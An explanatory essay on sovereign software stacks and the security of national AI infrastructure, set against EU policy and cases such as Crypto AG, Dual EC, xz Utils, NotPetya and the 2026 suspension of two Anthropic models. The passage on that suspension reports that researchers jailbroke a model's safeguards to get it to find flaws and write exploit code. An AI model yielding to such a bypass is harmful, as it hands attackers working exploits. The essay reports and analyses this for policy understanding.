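# Sovereign software stacks and the security of national AI infrastructure

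## What is a sovereign software stack, and whom should it keep out?

A software stack is the set of programs a computer system needs to do its work, each relying on the one beneath it. A sovereign stack is one whose layers a state, or firms under that state's law, can control, maintain and keep running without a foreign supplier. Some governments hope such stacks will keep their files away from foreign intelligence services, or keep their systems running through a diplomatic dispute. Others want to save licence fees or support a local software industry. In AI, this goal is called "sovereign AI", which *The State of Sovereign AI* (Gerosa, Hermansen and colleagues, 2025) defines as developing AI with minimal reliance on external actors. Whether a sovereign stack makes a country's computing more secure may depend on who is attacking.

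Sarkar (2026), in *Searching for European Alternatives*, dates the concept of digital sovereignty to the late 1990s and its rise to 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance. Sarkar also collected 22 decisions by European public bodies between 2005 and 2025 to leave a market-leading product. The French Gendarmerie, a national police force, moved to the free office suite OpenOffice in 2005 to cut costs, and began work on its own operating system in 2008. Digital sovereignty was a stated motive in only one of the fifteen decisions before 2020, Barcelona's in 2016, but in six of the seven from 2020 onwards. Sarkar chose prominent cases, not a representative sample, so the count is better evidence of how governments justify switching than of how many have switched.

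By late 2026 the movement had money and draft laws behind it. In a foreword to the survey by Gerosa and colleagues, Mark Collier of the Linux Foundation counted more than 40 national or sector-specific projects in the 18 months to August 2025, and over $20 billion in public commitments across Europe, the Middle East and Asia. The foundation promotes open-source software, which Collier presents as the answer to the problem. The clearest sign of official support is the European Technological Sovereignty Package, which the European Commission presented on 3 June 2026. It consists of a second Chips Act, a Cloud and AI Development Act, a strategy for open-source software and a roadmap for AI in the energy sector (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, argued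 that Europe could not risk depending on others for the technology that keeps hospitals and power grids running.

According to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), EU firms' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, while three non-EU hyperscalers, the companies that run very large global clouds, hold over 70%. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and €120 billion for semiconductors in response, but notes that most of the headline figures are targets for mobilising money. Euronews's *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that in November members of the European Parliament were pressing for the cloud act as a way to gain control over essential technologies and help European industry grow. The European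 Parliament's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), last updated on 18 November, still describes the act as a proposal and notes that several mostly non-EU companies and groups consider it discriminatory.

### The layers, and what each one gives

A national AI system, say one that helps a tax office to pick out suspicious returns, has roughly six layers. From the bottom up:

- The chip does the arithmetic, and its firmware is the small built-in program that runs before anything else. Whoever writes the firmware may be able to read or alter what the machine does afterwards, and whoever makes the chips decides who can buy them.
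- The operating system, such as Windows or Linux, shares out the machine among programs. Its maker writes the rules on what each program may see, and can send new code to installed machines through an update channel.
- A cloud is a stock of computers that customers rent over a network. The operator holds the administrators' keys and can stop a customer's work at any moment, or copy it unless encryption stands in the way.
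- The AI framework is the library of code, PyTorch for example, with which developers build and run models. Control here largely settles which chips a model can run on without a rewrite.
- Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough hardware can run the model, including after its developer has withdrawn the service.
- The application is what the tax inspector sees on the screen. Its owner chooses which data the model receives and what happens as a result of its answers.

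Control of a lower layer mostly gives power over the layers above it. A ministry can write its own application around a domestically trained model and still have to trust the cloud operator, the operating system and the firmware, because each of them handles the data before the application does. Controlling the top two layers is cheaper and more visible than controlling the bottom two, which may be why so many national projects begin with a model. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University uses a broader list. It counts energy and networking as part of the hardware, and adds talent, capital, research, governance and security, which it says policy discussions often neglect.

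### Four things called "sovereign"

Control of a layer can mean that the provider keeps the data in the country, employs nationals to run the service, has domestic owners, or can build and repair the code. Sellers and ministers use "sovereign" for all four. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out four ascending "assurance levels" for cloud services, which come fairly close to separating these meanings.

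At level 1 the main requirement is location. The provider must have an establishment in the EU and keep its infrastructure and its customers' data there, but it may have a foreign owner and, under safeguards, use support staff abroad. Location alone does not settle whose law applies. *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (Ruohonen, Stark and colleagues, 2026) points to laws with extraterritorial effect, such as the US CLOUD Act, which may subject a data centre in one country to another country's legal demands. A similar problem arises with the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, which markets "sovereign" infrastructure for language models to foreign governments. CSET observes that the buyers host the system locally but still depend on Chinese technology.

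Requiring nationals to operate the system addresses a different risk, that a foreign engineer holds an administrator's password. Level 2 requires staff and technical support inside the EU, and level 3 requires EU citizens. Local staff can refuse a request they recognise as improper, but they can do little if the foreign parent company stops the licences or an update contains something harmful that they cannot detect.

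A domestically owned provider has no foreign parent company. Level 3 excludes providers controlled by a foreign state or company, although the Commission can open the level to some of them by a separate legal act. A domestically owned provider may still run entirely on foreign software, so the ability to build and repair the code is the most demanding of the four. At level 4, a provider must show that no foreign state or company has effective control over the design, maintenance and evolution of its software, and the annex expressly counts influence over security fixes as control. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, treats the ability to develop, verify and evolve software as a question of technological agency in its own right. She thinks this ability matters more as AI systems take over writing code, since a country that writes its own programs with a foreign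 AI has shifted its dependence from the software to the AI.

Agencies do not always achieve the four kinds of sovereignty in that order. Anyone may read and change Linux's source code, so an agency can repair it with its own engineers while running it on rented servers abroad. That agency has the kind of sovereignty that is hardest to achieve but lacks the easiest. The levels also leave out hardware, so a cloud can reach level 4 on foreign chips.

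### Partial sovereignty

That gap makes more sense if, as CSET argues, full independence is a false standard. CSET says policymakers see a "false binary" between closed, wholly indigenous stacks and fully open, interoperable ones, and have no language for what lies in between. In practice, countries build a mixture. India trains models for its own languages and funds public computing, but relies on Nvidia and AMD for processors and on American hyperscalers for much of its cloud. Singapore has its own family of open models for South-East Asian languages and uses both American and Chinese suppliers. France backs the model developer Mistral and several chip designers but still uses foreign chips. Even the United States, by far the best supplied, depends on foreign supply chains and plans to reduce that dependence. CSET adds that for a country behind the technological frontier, getting AI into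 use quickly can matter more than owning it. Governments would therefore do better to ask which layers to control and which dependencies to accept.

This is accurate as a description, though CSET offers five short illustrative cases, which cannot prove that full independence is out of reach for every country. China, which makes its own chips, clouds and models, is well ahead of the three that depend on imports. CSET's advice to Washington raises a more serious problem. CSET argues that the United States can remain closely tied to its allies' AI systems through "critical chokepoints" such as advanced chips, cloud services and models, even as those allies seek more autonomy. That may reassure American officials, but for European officials it describes the risk, because a sovereign stack should first remove the dependencies that somebody could use as leverage.

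The European Commission sits somewhat awkwardly between the two positions. In its communication *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), it insists that technological sovereignty "does not mean isolation, protectionism, or tech decoupling", but on the same page calls for progress towards "a full European technology stack". The Commission's 2025 Cloud Sovereignty Framework, a scoring scheme for cloud purchases, gives its top mark only to services with no critical non-EU dependencies. Ruohonen and colleagues doubt that European firms have much ability, if any, to independently develop the technology underlying such a cloud, but they find the scheme useful for comparing clouds.

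### Two attackers, three properties

Security specialists usually divide their subject into three properties. Confidentiality means that nobody reads the tax records or copies the model's weights without permission. Integrity means that systems do what they should, and that nobody has secretly changed the records, the code or the model's behaviour. Availability means that systems keep running. An attack on one property can leave the others intact. For example, a spy who wants to go on reading a ministry's mail has good reason to keep the mail server running.

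Two kinds of hostile state threaten these properties. The supplier state is the government with legal power over the company that supplies a product. It can order the company to hand over data, alter its code or stop serving a customer, and it needs no technical flaw to do so. The outside attacker has no such power, so it has to break in with a stolen password, a bribed employee or a flaw in the software. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which attackers can use before the vendor knows of them or has fixed them.

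European law already draws a similar line between technical security and sovereignty. The European Commission describes the EU's main network security directive as concerned entirely with technical cybersecurity, and says that technical certification cannot settle sovereignty concerns. It proposes the Cloud and AI Development Act to deal with foreign legal power over data and with decisions abroad that could disrupt a service. Warso and Irion (2026) object in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the act still handles sovereignty with the tools of information-security risk regulation, and they expect it to preserve the status quo.

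A formula from Ruohonen and colleagues helps to show what separates the two attackers. They express the risk that a customer runs with a cloud vendor as

φ = α × β × ζ × ρ × I

where α is the share of the customer's software components that sit in the vendor's cloud, β the strength of lock-in (how hard it is to leave), ζ the extent to which foreign law applies, ρ the probability of a harmful event and I its impact, all between 0 and 1. For American clouds in Europe they suggest a β above 0.9. Suppose an agency keeps eight of its ten components there, foreign law applies in full, and a total cut-off has a 5% chance of happening. Then φ is 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.05 × 1, or 0.036. If the agency moves everything onto its own premises, α is zero and so is φ.

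That zero is right for only one route. The agency's own servers still run an operating system that some vendor supplies and can update. The formula also leaves out how hard those servers are to break into, which is what matters to an outside attacker. This second risk is ψ. The hypothesis to test is that a national stack lowers φ, the risk from the supplier state, but may raise ψ. A domestic product may have a smaller community of defenders, meaning the vendor's staff, independent researchers, users and agencies who look for flaws and fix them. But variety could help, since an attack on a global product would not automatically work on a national one. The grid below gives invented but ordinary examples of what each attacker might do.

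| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier state (compels the vendor) | A court orders a foreign cloud company to hand over a ministry's mail | A government makes a vendor hide an access route in an update for one country's machines | Sanctions oblige a vendor to end licences, repairs or access to a model |
| Outside attacker (must break in) | Hackers use a zero-day to copy a national model's weights | Intruders alter training data so that a fraud detector ignores certain firms | Malicious software wipes the computers that run a power grid |

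The risk that a supplier's home state could make a service unavailable has become the most vivid one in European politics. Nine days after the Commission presented its package, a leading American AI model was abruptly suspended. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* describes the suspension as a concrete demonstration of the dependency European policymakers had warned about.

The threats in the table's two rows overlap. A supplier state that loses its legal hold over a country's software still has its hackers, so it becomes an outside attacker, often a very capable one, and the quality of the national product then matters against it too. Law can also help a state break in. A government could collect zero-days by requiring companies to report software flaws to it before anyone is known to have exploited them, and the European Commission's criteria require a provider with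 a foreign owner to guarantee that the owner's country has no such law. Conversely, an outside attacker who breaks into a vendor, including a domestic one, can send its own code through the vendor's update channel, which gives it much of a supplier state's reach for as long as the intrusion lasts.

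## Does home-built software keep foreign governments from hiding access in it?

A state that wants hidden access to another country's computers has four main ways to get it. It can legally order a company in its jurisdiction to help, get a weakness written into a technical standard that vendors everywhere follow, arrange for a product to leave the factory already weakened, or send harmful code to installed machines through software updates. Home-built software removes most of the danger of a legal order. It protects less against the other three, because a foreign intelligence service can still target the standards, the borrowed code and the domestic vendor.

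### Orders to the vendor

A legal order is the easiest way for a supplier state to gain access, since the vendor does the work. The US CLOUD Act covers stored data, but courts have also tried to make vendors change their code. In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple publicly refused, and the government dropped the demand in March after finding another way in. Intelligence orders often require secrecy, so outsiders cannot tell how many vendors have complied.

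The clearest gain from buying domestically is that a vendor with its owners, engineers and servers at home can ignore a foreign court. This protection weakens if the vendor has a subsidiary or its best customers in the country that gives the order. Storing data at home is not enough alone, so only the upper two of the four assurance levels in the European Commission's proposed cloud scheme offer much protection against a foreign order to the vendor.

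### A supplier with a secret owner

Governments bought encryption machines made in Switzerland by Crypto AG to keep their messages secret. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), published in the Washington Post, revealed that the CIA had read the encrypted messages of allies and adversaries for decades. GPDel, the committee that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services, then investigated. According to its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), American services at first used the firm with the agreement of its Swedish owner. In 1970 American services and German foreign intelligence became joint owners, and the Germans pulled out at the end of 1993. Crypto AG exported "weak" devices, whose encryption a capable service could break with realistic effort.

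The Americans and West Germans used their access to Crypto AG's machines to monitor Iran's leaders during the 1979 hostage crisis and to pass intelligence about Argentina's military to Britain during the Falklands War, according to a reprint of the Post's investigation in the Daily Herald. The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected it had ties to the West. Avoiding its machines protected their own messages, but American spies still learned a good deal from other countries' exchanges with Moscow and Beijing.

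To Switzerland, however, Crypto AG looked like a domestic vendor. Swiss federal police investigated its ownership in 1994 and 1995 but had to stop without finding out who owned it. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that foreign services owned the firm, but told the police that it had no sign of this. It also did not tell the responsible minister, according to Electrospaces' *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020). Rules that admit only domestically owned providers, like the upper levels of the Commission's scheme, assume that the authorities can find out who the owner is, which the police of a well-run state could not do in this case.

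Even so, every check GPDel learned of showed that Crypto AG had never sold weak devices to the Swiss authorities. Swiss specialists could examine the machines and sometimes influence their design, because the firm developed and built them in Switzerland. Another firm did sell insecure devices to the federal administration, including the intelligence services. Swiss specialists found weaknesses in several types of device and repaired them. GPDel concluded that the federal government can secure its cryptography only through a domestic industry, preferably one with proven Swiss owners, because it has almost no influence over whether a foreign supplier is trustworthy.

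That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence. The Swiss government seems to have been protected mainly by specialists who could take a machine apart and find its flaws, a skill GPDel calls inseparable from the ability to break foreign codes. Some of the knowledge also came from abroad, since the Swiss service got reliable access to Crypto AG's methods only because the Americans agreed. But a domestic factory made the specialists' work much easier, an advantage a foreign supplier can rarely match.

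Keeping such a factory open is hard for a small country. Crypto AG's successor firms needed export customers to survive, but in June 2020 the Swiss government postponed decisions on their export applications during a criminal case. The defence ministry had pointed out that Switzerland depended on these firms, but it could not say how a bankruptcy would affect the army.

### A standard with a skeleton key

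A vendor that writes all its own code can still build in someone else's weakness by following a bad standard. The best-documented example is Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, a method for generating random numbers. Computers need random numbers to make encryption keys, so they collect a little true randomness and use an algorithm to stretch it into a long stream of numbers that nobody else should be able to predict.

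Dual EC works with points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object whose points can be added together. Its standard fixes two public points, P and Q. At each step the generator holds a secret number s and computes

r = x(s · Q) and s′ = x(s · P)

where s · Q means Q added to itself s times, and x takes the first coordinate of the resulting point. The generator outputs most of r, and s′ becomes its next secret. Going from s to s · Q is easy, but nobody knows a practical way back. The trouble comes if the person who chose the points knows a number d for which P = d · Q. An eavesdropper with d can then proceed as follows:

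1. See one output r, and from it rebuild the point s · Q.
2. Multiply that point by d. Because d · (s · Q) = s · P, the result is s · P.
3. Take its first coordinate, which is s′, the generator's next secret.
4. Run the generator forward and predict every later number, including the encryption keys.

The generator leaves out two of the 32 bytes of r, so the eavesdropper has to try 65,536 possible values for them, which is little work for a computer. No attack of this kind on Dual EC is publicly known to work without d.

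*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces how the method became a standard. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied it, although the American standards agency NIST did not name the NSA as the source in the documents it issued at the time. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked where Q came from. A colleague from industry answered that Q was essentially the public half of a random private key, and that the NSA had blocked an alternative way of generating it. The alternative would have made it much harder for the designers to know d. Meanwhile the United States objected to an entire draft from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and sent a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC. ISO published its standard with Dual EC in 2005, and NIST followed in June 2006.

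Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed the possible back door at a conference in August 2007. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers, and kept the standard. In September 2013, newspapers used the Snowden documents to report on the NSA's efforts to weaken cryptography. NIST then "strongly" advised against using Dual EC, according to Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013). It removed the method from its recommendations the following April, according to Techdirt's *NIST Finally Removes NSA-Compromised Crypto Algorithm From Random Number Generator Recommendations* (2014). By then dozens of commercial software libraries contained it. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make it the default in one of them.

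Bernstein and colleagues think the documents strongly suggest a deliberate attack on the whole system of standards, and it is hard to explain otherwise why the alternative was blocked. The proof is incomplete because nobody has published the secret value d. Even without that proof, a programmer in any country who implemented Dual EC faithfully, on a domestic computer for a domestic ministry, would have reproduced the back door.

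A state can avoid this by writing its own standards, as China and Russia have done with their national ciphers. But it then loses some of the outsiders who might find faults in them. The early critics of Dual EC included a Norwegian, two researchers in the Netherlands and the two at Microsoft, none of whom would have had much reason to study one country's private standard. Dual EC was one of four generators in NIST's draft and was thousands of times slower than the others, so a national vendor with one good cryptographer who read the public criticism could have left it out without writing a new standard.

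An intruder can also take over a weakness already built into domestic software. In December 2015 the American firm Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of some of its network devices. For American agencies, this was home-built software. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reverse-engineered dozens of versions of it. Juniper had used Dual EC with a Q of its own choosing, and an intruder had replaced that Q with another. Anyone who knew the matching d could then decrypt traffic by listening to it. Checkoway and colleagues found that, because two parts of the code shared one counter, the program skipped a further random-number generator that was meant to be applied to Dual EC's output. Juniper had said that this generator made the attack impossible. The researchers put their own Q into a real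 device and carried out the attack successfully.

### Clean source code, altered program

Owning and reading the source code seems to offer a way out, and many arguments for national software rest on it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, why it is not enough. People read source code, but a machine runs a binary, the file of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from the source. Thompson's attack goes through the compiler:

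1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it translates the program that checks login passwords, it adds a secret password that always works. The login program's own source stays clean.
2. Anyone who reads the compiler's source would notice this. So the attacker adds another instruction: whenever the compiler translates a new copy of itself, it inserts both tricks.
3. The attacker translates this doctored source once and installs the resulting compiler.
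4. The attacker deletes both tricks from the source.

From then on, the source code of both the login program and the compiler is clean, but anyone who rebuilds either with the installed compiler gets the secret password back. Thompson added that the same could happen at lower levels, even in a processor's microcode. A ministry that rebuilds its whole operating system from source that its own staff have read is therefore still trusting the compiler it started with. The gap between what people can read and what machines run is even wider for AI models, whose weights nobody can read as code, and for AI chips, in which some governments have alleged back doors.

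One partial answer is the reproducible build, in which everyone who starts from the same source and tools gets the same binary, bit for bit. Developers have to remove incidental differences such as timestamps, and the volunteers behind the Linux distribution Debian have spent years on this. Independent parties can then build a program separately and compare results, and a difference shows that someone has altered one of the binaries or the machine that made it. The comparison won't reveal a corrupted compiler if they all use it, because they will all get the same corrupted binary.

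The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a test called diverse double-compiling to detect code hidden in a compiler but absent from its source. The tester translates the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, which produces a working copy, then uses that copy to translate the same source again. If the suspect compiler has no hidden code, the result should match, byte for byte, what the suspect compiler produces from its own source. Hidden code would show up as a difference, unless the unrelated compiler contained matching hidden code.

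Neither method requires a domestic vendor. A state can check one foreign compiler against another maker's, which is far cheaper than writing its own. Both methods show only that a binary matches its source, not that the source is secure, so neither would have caught the flaw in Dual EC.

### How much of a national Linux is national?

Most national operating systems begin with code from elsewhere. The French Gendarmerie's system is a version of Ubuntu, which the British company Canonical builds from Debian, an international volunteer project. Systems of this kind use the Linux kernel, written by developers all over the world, most of them employed by foreign companies. They also include a compiler, a standard library of basic functions, programs for encryption and remote login, a desktop and a web browser, all from projects with contributors in many countries. Debian offers tens of thousands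 of such packages. The national part is usually the choice of packages, their settings, some added security tools and the update servers. These give a state real control over what its machines install and when, but its engineers have written only a small part of the code those machines run.

In March 2024, Freund (2024) reported a back door in xz Utils, a set of tools for compressing files, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. He had noticed that remote logins on his Debian system had become slow, with a failed login taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Administrators use the login program, OpenSSH, to control servers from a distance. OpenSSH does not itself use xz, but Debian and several other distributions had modified it to report its status to systemd, the program that starts and supervises a Linux machine's services. One of systemd's libraries relies on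 xz, so the compression code ended up inside OpenSSH. The back door took over a function for checking login keys, and Freund thought that it probably let its owner get in without permission.

The attacker had split the back door in two. Most of it was disguised among the project's public test files, which nobody had reason to inspect. The line that triggered it was in the release archive, the packaged source from which distributors build, but not in the public repository where people review changes. The back door activated only in builds of Debian-type or Red Hat-type packages for 64-bit PC processors, and it was designed to evade debugging tools. Freund concluded that the person who had submitted the files was either directly involved or the victim of a severe break-in, and thought a break-in less likely.

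Reproducible builds alone would have missed this, because two honest builders starting from the same archive would have produced the same compromised library. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra line, but release archives normally contain some generated files that the repository lacks, so the difference would not have looked alarming in itself.

A national system built on Debian would have inherited the back door as readily as any other system, though perhaps not before it was discovered. The two affected versions of xz had mostly reached only pre-release editions of Linux distributions, so an agency that waits for stable editions would probably have avoided them. It would also have benefited from Freund's discovery for free. The xz case does not prove that a government was responsible, but it shows that an intelligence service could reach a sovereign operating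 system without infiltrating its vendor, by placing one helpful contributor in a small project that the vendor relies on.

### The update channel at home

A domestic vendor is also a target, and an unusually convenient one for an attacker who wants to harm a single country. Firms used M.E.Doc, an accounting program from the Ukrainian company Intellect Service, to deal with the Ukrainian tax system. Cisco Talos, whose security team investigated at the company, reported in *The MeDoc Connection* that 80% of Ukrainian businesses used the program.

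In 2017 attackers put a back door into three M.E.Doc updates, dated 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. On each infected machine the back door collected the company's name, official registration number and e-mail passwords, then checked for instructions every two minutes. The registration numbers would have let the attackers pick out individual Ukrainian firms and agencies. On 27 June someone logged in to the vendor's update server with a stolen administrator's password and redirected its traffic to a machine elsewhere. Malicious code now known as NotPetya spread for just over three hours before the attackers restored the server's settings. Talos found that every installation came through M.E.Doc's update system, and Ukrainian police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies in Ukraine alone.

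NotPetya looked like ransomware. *Analysis of TeleBots cunning backdoor* (2017), by the Slovak security company ESET, describes how it encrypted a computer's data and demanded $300 in bitcoin, but its makers did what they could to make recovery very unlikely. ESET attributed the attack to a group it calls TeleBots, and the British and American governments later blamed the Russian military.

Russia had no legal power over Intellect Service, so it could not order the company to send out a harmful update, but the attackers got the same result with a stolen password. The choice of a national product even helped them, because a program for Ukrainian tax returns runs almost entirely on the machines of organisations that do business in Ukraine, and the attackers had little need to sort their victims. Multinational companies with offices there were also harmed. Public cases of a government ordering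 its own vendor to send out a harmful update are much harder to find than cases of intruders doing so, perhaps because a vendor under orders has good reason to keep quiet.

Intellect Service is not a fair test of every domestic vendor, because it made an accounting package and a state that commissions an operating system can demand far stricter protection. Digital signatures on updates help if the vendor keeps the signing key off the network, since customers' machines will then refuse files from a redirected server. They do not help when intruders change the code before the vendor signs it. Juniper, a much larger company, also shipped code that an intruder had altered. Home-built software forces a former supplier state to break in, which improves security if the domestic vendor is well protected but, as M.E.Doc shows, does little otherwise.

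### Can a government inspect foreign code instead?

Some governments have tried to keep using foreign products while doing their own checks on them. Microsoft, among others, lets governments read its source code at special centres. Britain went furthest with the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury in November 2010 to examine the Chinese company's telecoms equipment. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff held the highest British security clearance, and an oversight board led by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supervised their work. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters each year.

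The centre was good at finding flaws. In 2018 its 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019). Some were elementary, such as default passwords. The NCSC believed poor engineering had caused the flaws, not Chinese state interference. A reviewer cannot always be sure of that, because a skilful back door may look exactly like a mistake. The code for Juniper's shared counter, for example, does not show whether it was a mistake or deliberate.

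The centre found Thompson's problem harder. To know that equipment in British networks ran software built from the source code they had read, the staff needed to build the same binary themselves. Huawei's build process prevented this because some of its tools gave different results each time and its build machines held leftovers from earlier work. After eight years the centre had managed a repeatable build of only one product, a piece of broadband equipment, and no British operator could install that version. The board therefore could not be confident that the code its experts had examined was the code in use.

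Two years later the position was better. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that eight product builds met the NCSC's standard during 2020, that Huawei had fixed every vulnerability the centre reported, and that it had promised that source code and binaries would match for all officially released carrier products sold in Britain from December. The board still saw no overall improvement in software quality.

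By then, tighter US sanctions on Huawei were undermining the arrangement, for reasons unrelated to the code. The NCSC feared the sanctions would stop it from giving enough assurance about some products. In July 2020 it advised operators to stop buying them, and the government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. Because the centre was part of a sanctioned company, it had to move into a new legal entity to keep working.

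Inspection thus taught Britain more about Huawei's equipment than most buyers know about any product, domestic or foreign. But it did not give Britain control, because Huawei still wrote the next version and the Chinese government still had power over Huawei. The staff had to examine each product again as it changed, and they aimed to review every relevant product every two years. If a foreign vendor's builds are reproducible and many outsiders also read its code, inspection may protect against a tampered product almost as well as using a domestic supplier, though it cannot cancel a legal order to the vendor.

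A domestic vendor needs much the same inspection as a foreign one. The Swiss found bad devices by testing them. For more than two months, nobody appears to have checked M.E.Doc's updates closely enough to notice a back door. Britain needed about 40 cleared specialists to monitor one company. A state with fewer specialists might do best to assign them to inspect its own vendors' build machines and update servers, and the small foreign projects whose code those vendors distribute.

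## Can a foreign government switch a country's systems off?

A government that wants to stop another country's computers can forbid its own companies to serve that country, without hiding anything in the machines. How quickly this causes harm depends on which layer of the stack the foreign company supplies. A service that runs on the supplier's machines can disappear within hours, as it did for users of two American AI models in June 2026, while a program on the customer's own machines may run for years.

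### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to a small group of organisations that use it for defence. Two days later Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

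Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. Washington time the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. A formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. customers had lost access without warning.

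The directive, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). This covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, 2026, citing Reuters). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, while its other models kept working.

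Anthropic complied but objected publicly in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. It described the jailbreak as narrow and the flaws as minor and already known, and argued that recalling models on such grounds would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports later tests showing that several less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model tested could reproduce the exploit.

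Those are the company's own tests, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report, also thought the response was disproportionate. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of US export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). If Anthropic is right, foreign customers lost a service because of a misjudgement in Washington that they could not correct.

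Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that on 26 June Lutnick lifted restrictions on Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. It also offered officials earlier access to new models for testing.

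When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests, which then go to an older model. Foreign users had no say in the change. Lutnick also reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

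### Did Washington aim at foreigners?

Many European politicians called the suspension a "kill switch", and the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* said the threat had become real. The law professor Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks this misreads the case. The administration reportedly first asked for the models to be taken down for all users. It had no obvious power to ban Americans from using an American model at home, so it used export control, which applies to foreigners. On his reading, the distinction between nationalities came from the legal tool, not from any wish to hurt Europe.

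Christakis is probably right about the motive, but a hospital or ministry abroad has to plan for what the supplier state can do, and by his own account foreigners are the people it can most easily cut off. The staged return also favoured Americans, since on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its international partners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals. If model providers can do the same reliably, they could obey a similar directive in future without shutting out Americans, and Washington would face fewer complaints at home.

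The legal basis is shaky. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly notes that someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code. An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. These doubts did not protect anyone on 12 June, however, because Anthropic obeyed before negotiating. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department clear authority over remote access.

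### The prosecutor's e-mail

A government can also cut off individuals. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for war crimes and other grave crimes. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on its prosecutor, Karim Khan, and by the end of the year the United States had added ten more judges and prosecutors. Americans who provide them with services risk fines or up to 20 years in prison. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, a Justice Info article, cites a May 2025 Associated Press report that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft account and moved to a Swiss e-mail provider.

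Microsoft disputed this. In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft (2025) said that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. In February 2026, Microsoft vice-president Hugh Milward told British MPs that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to disconnect Khan (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). One MP replied that once the United States had sanctioned Khan, Microsoft had to follow. "We did," Milward answered, and added that the ICC switches its own users on and off. The court did not answer Justice Info's questions.

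In all these versions, Khan lost his account because of American sanctions, but they differ on who disconnected him. If Microsoft's version is correct, an international court in the Netherlands cut off its own chief prosecutor to comply with a foreign government's order.

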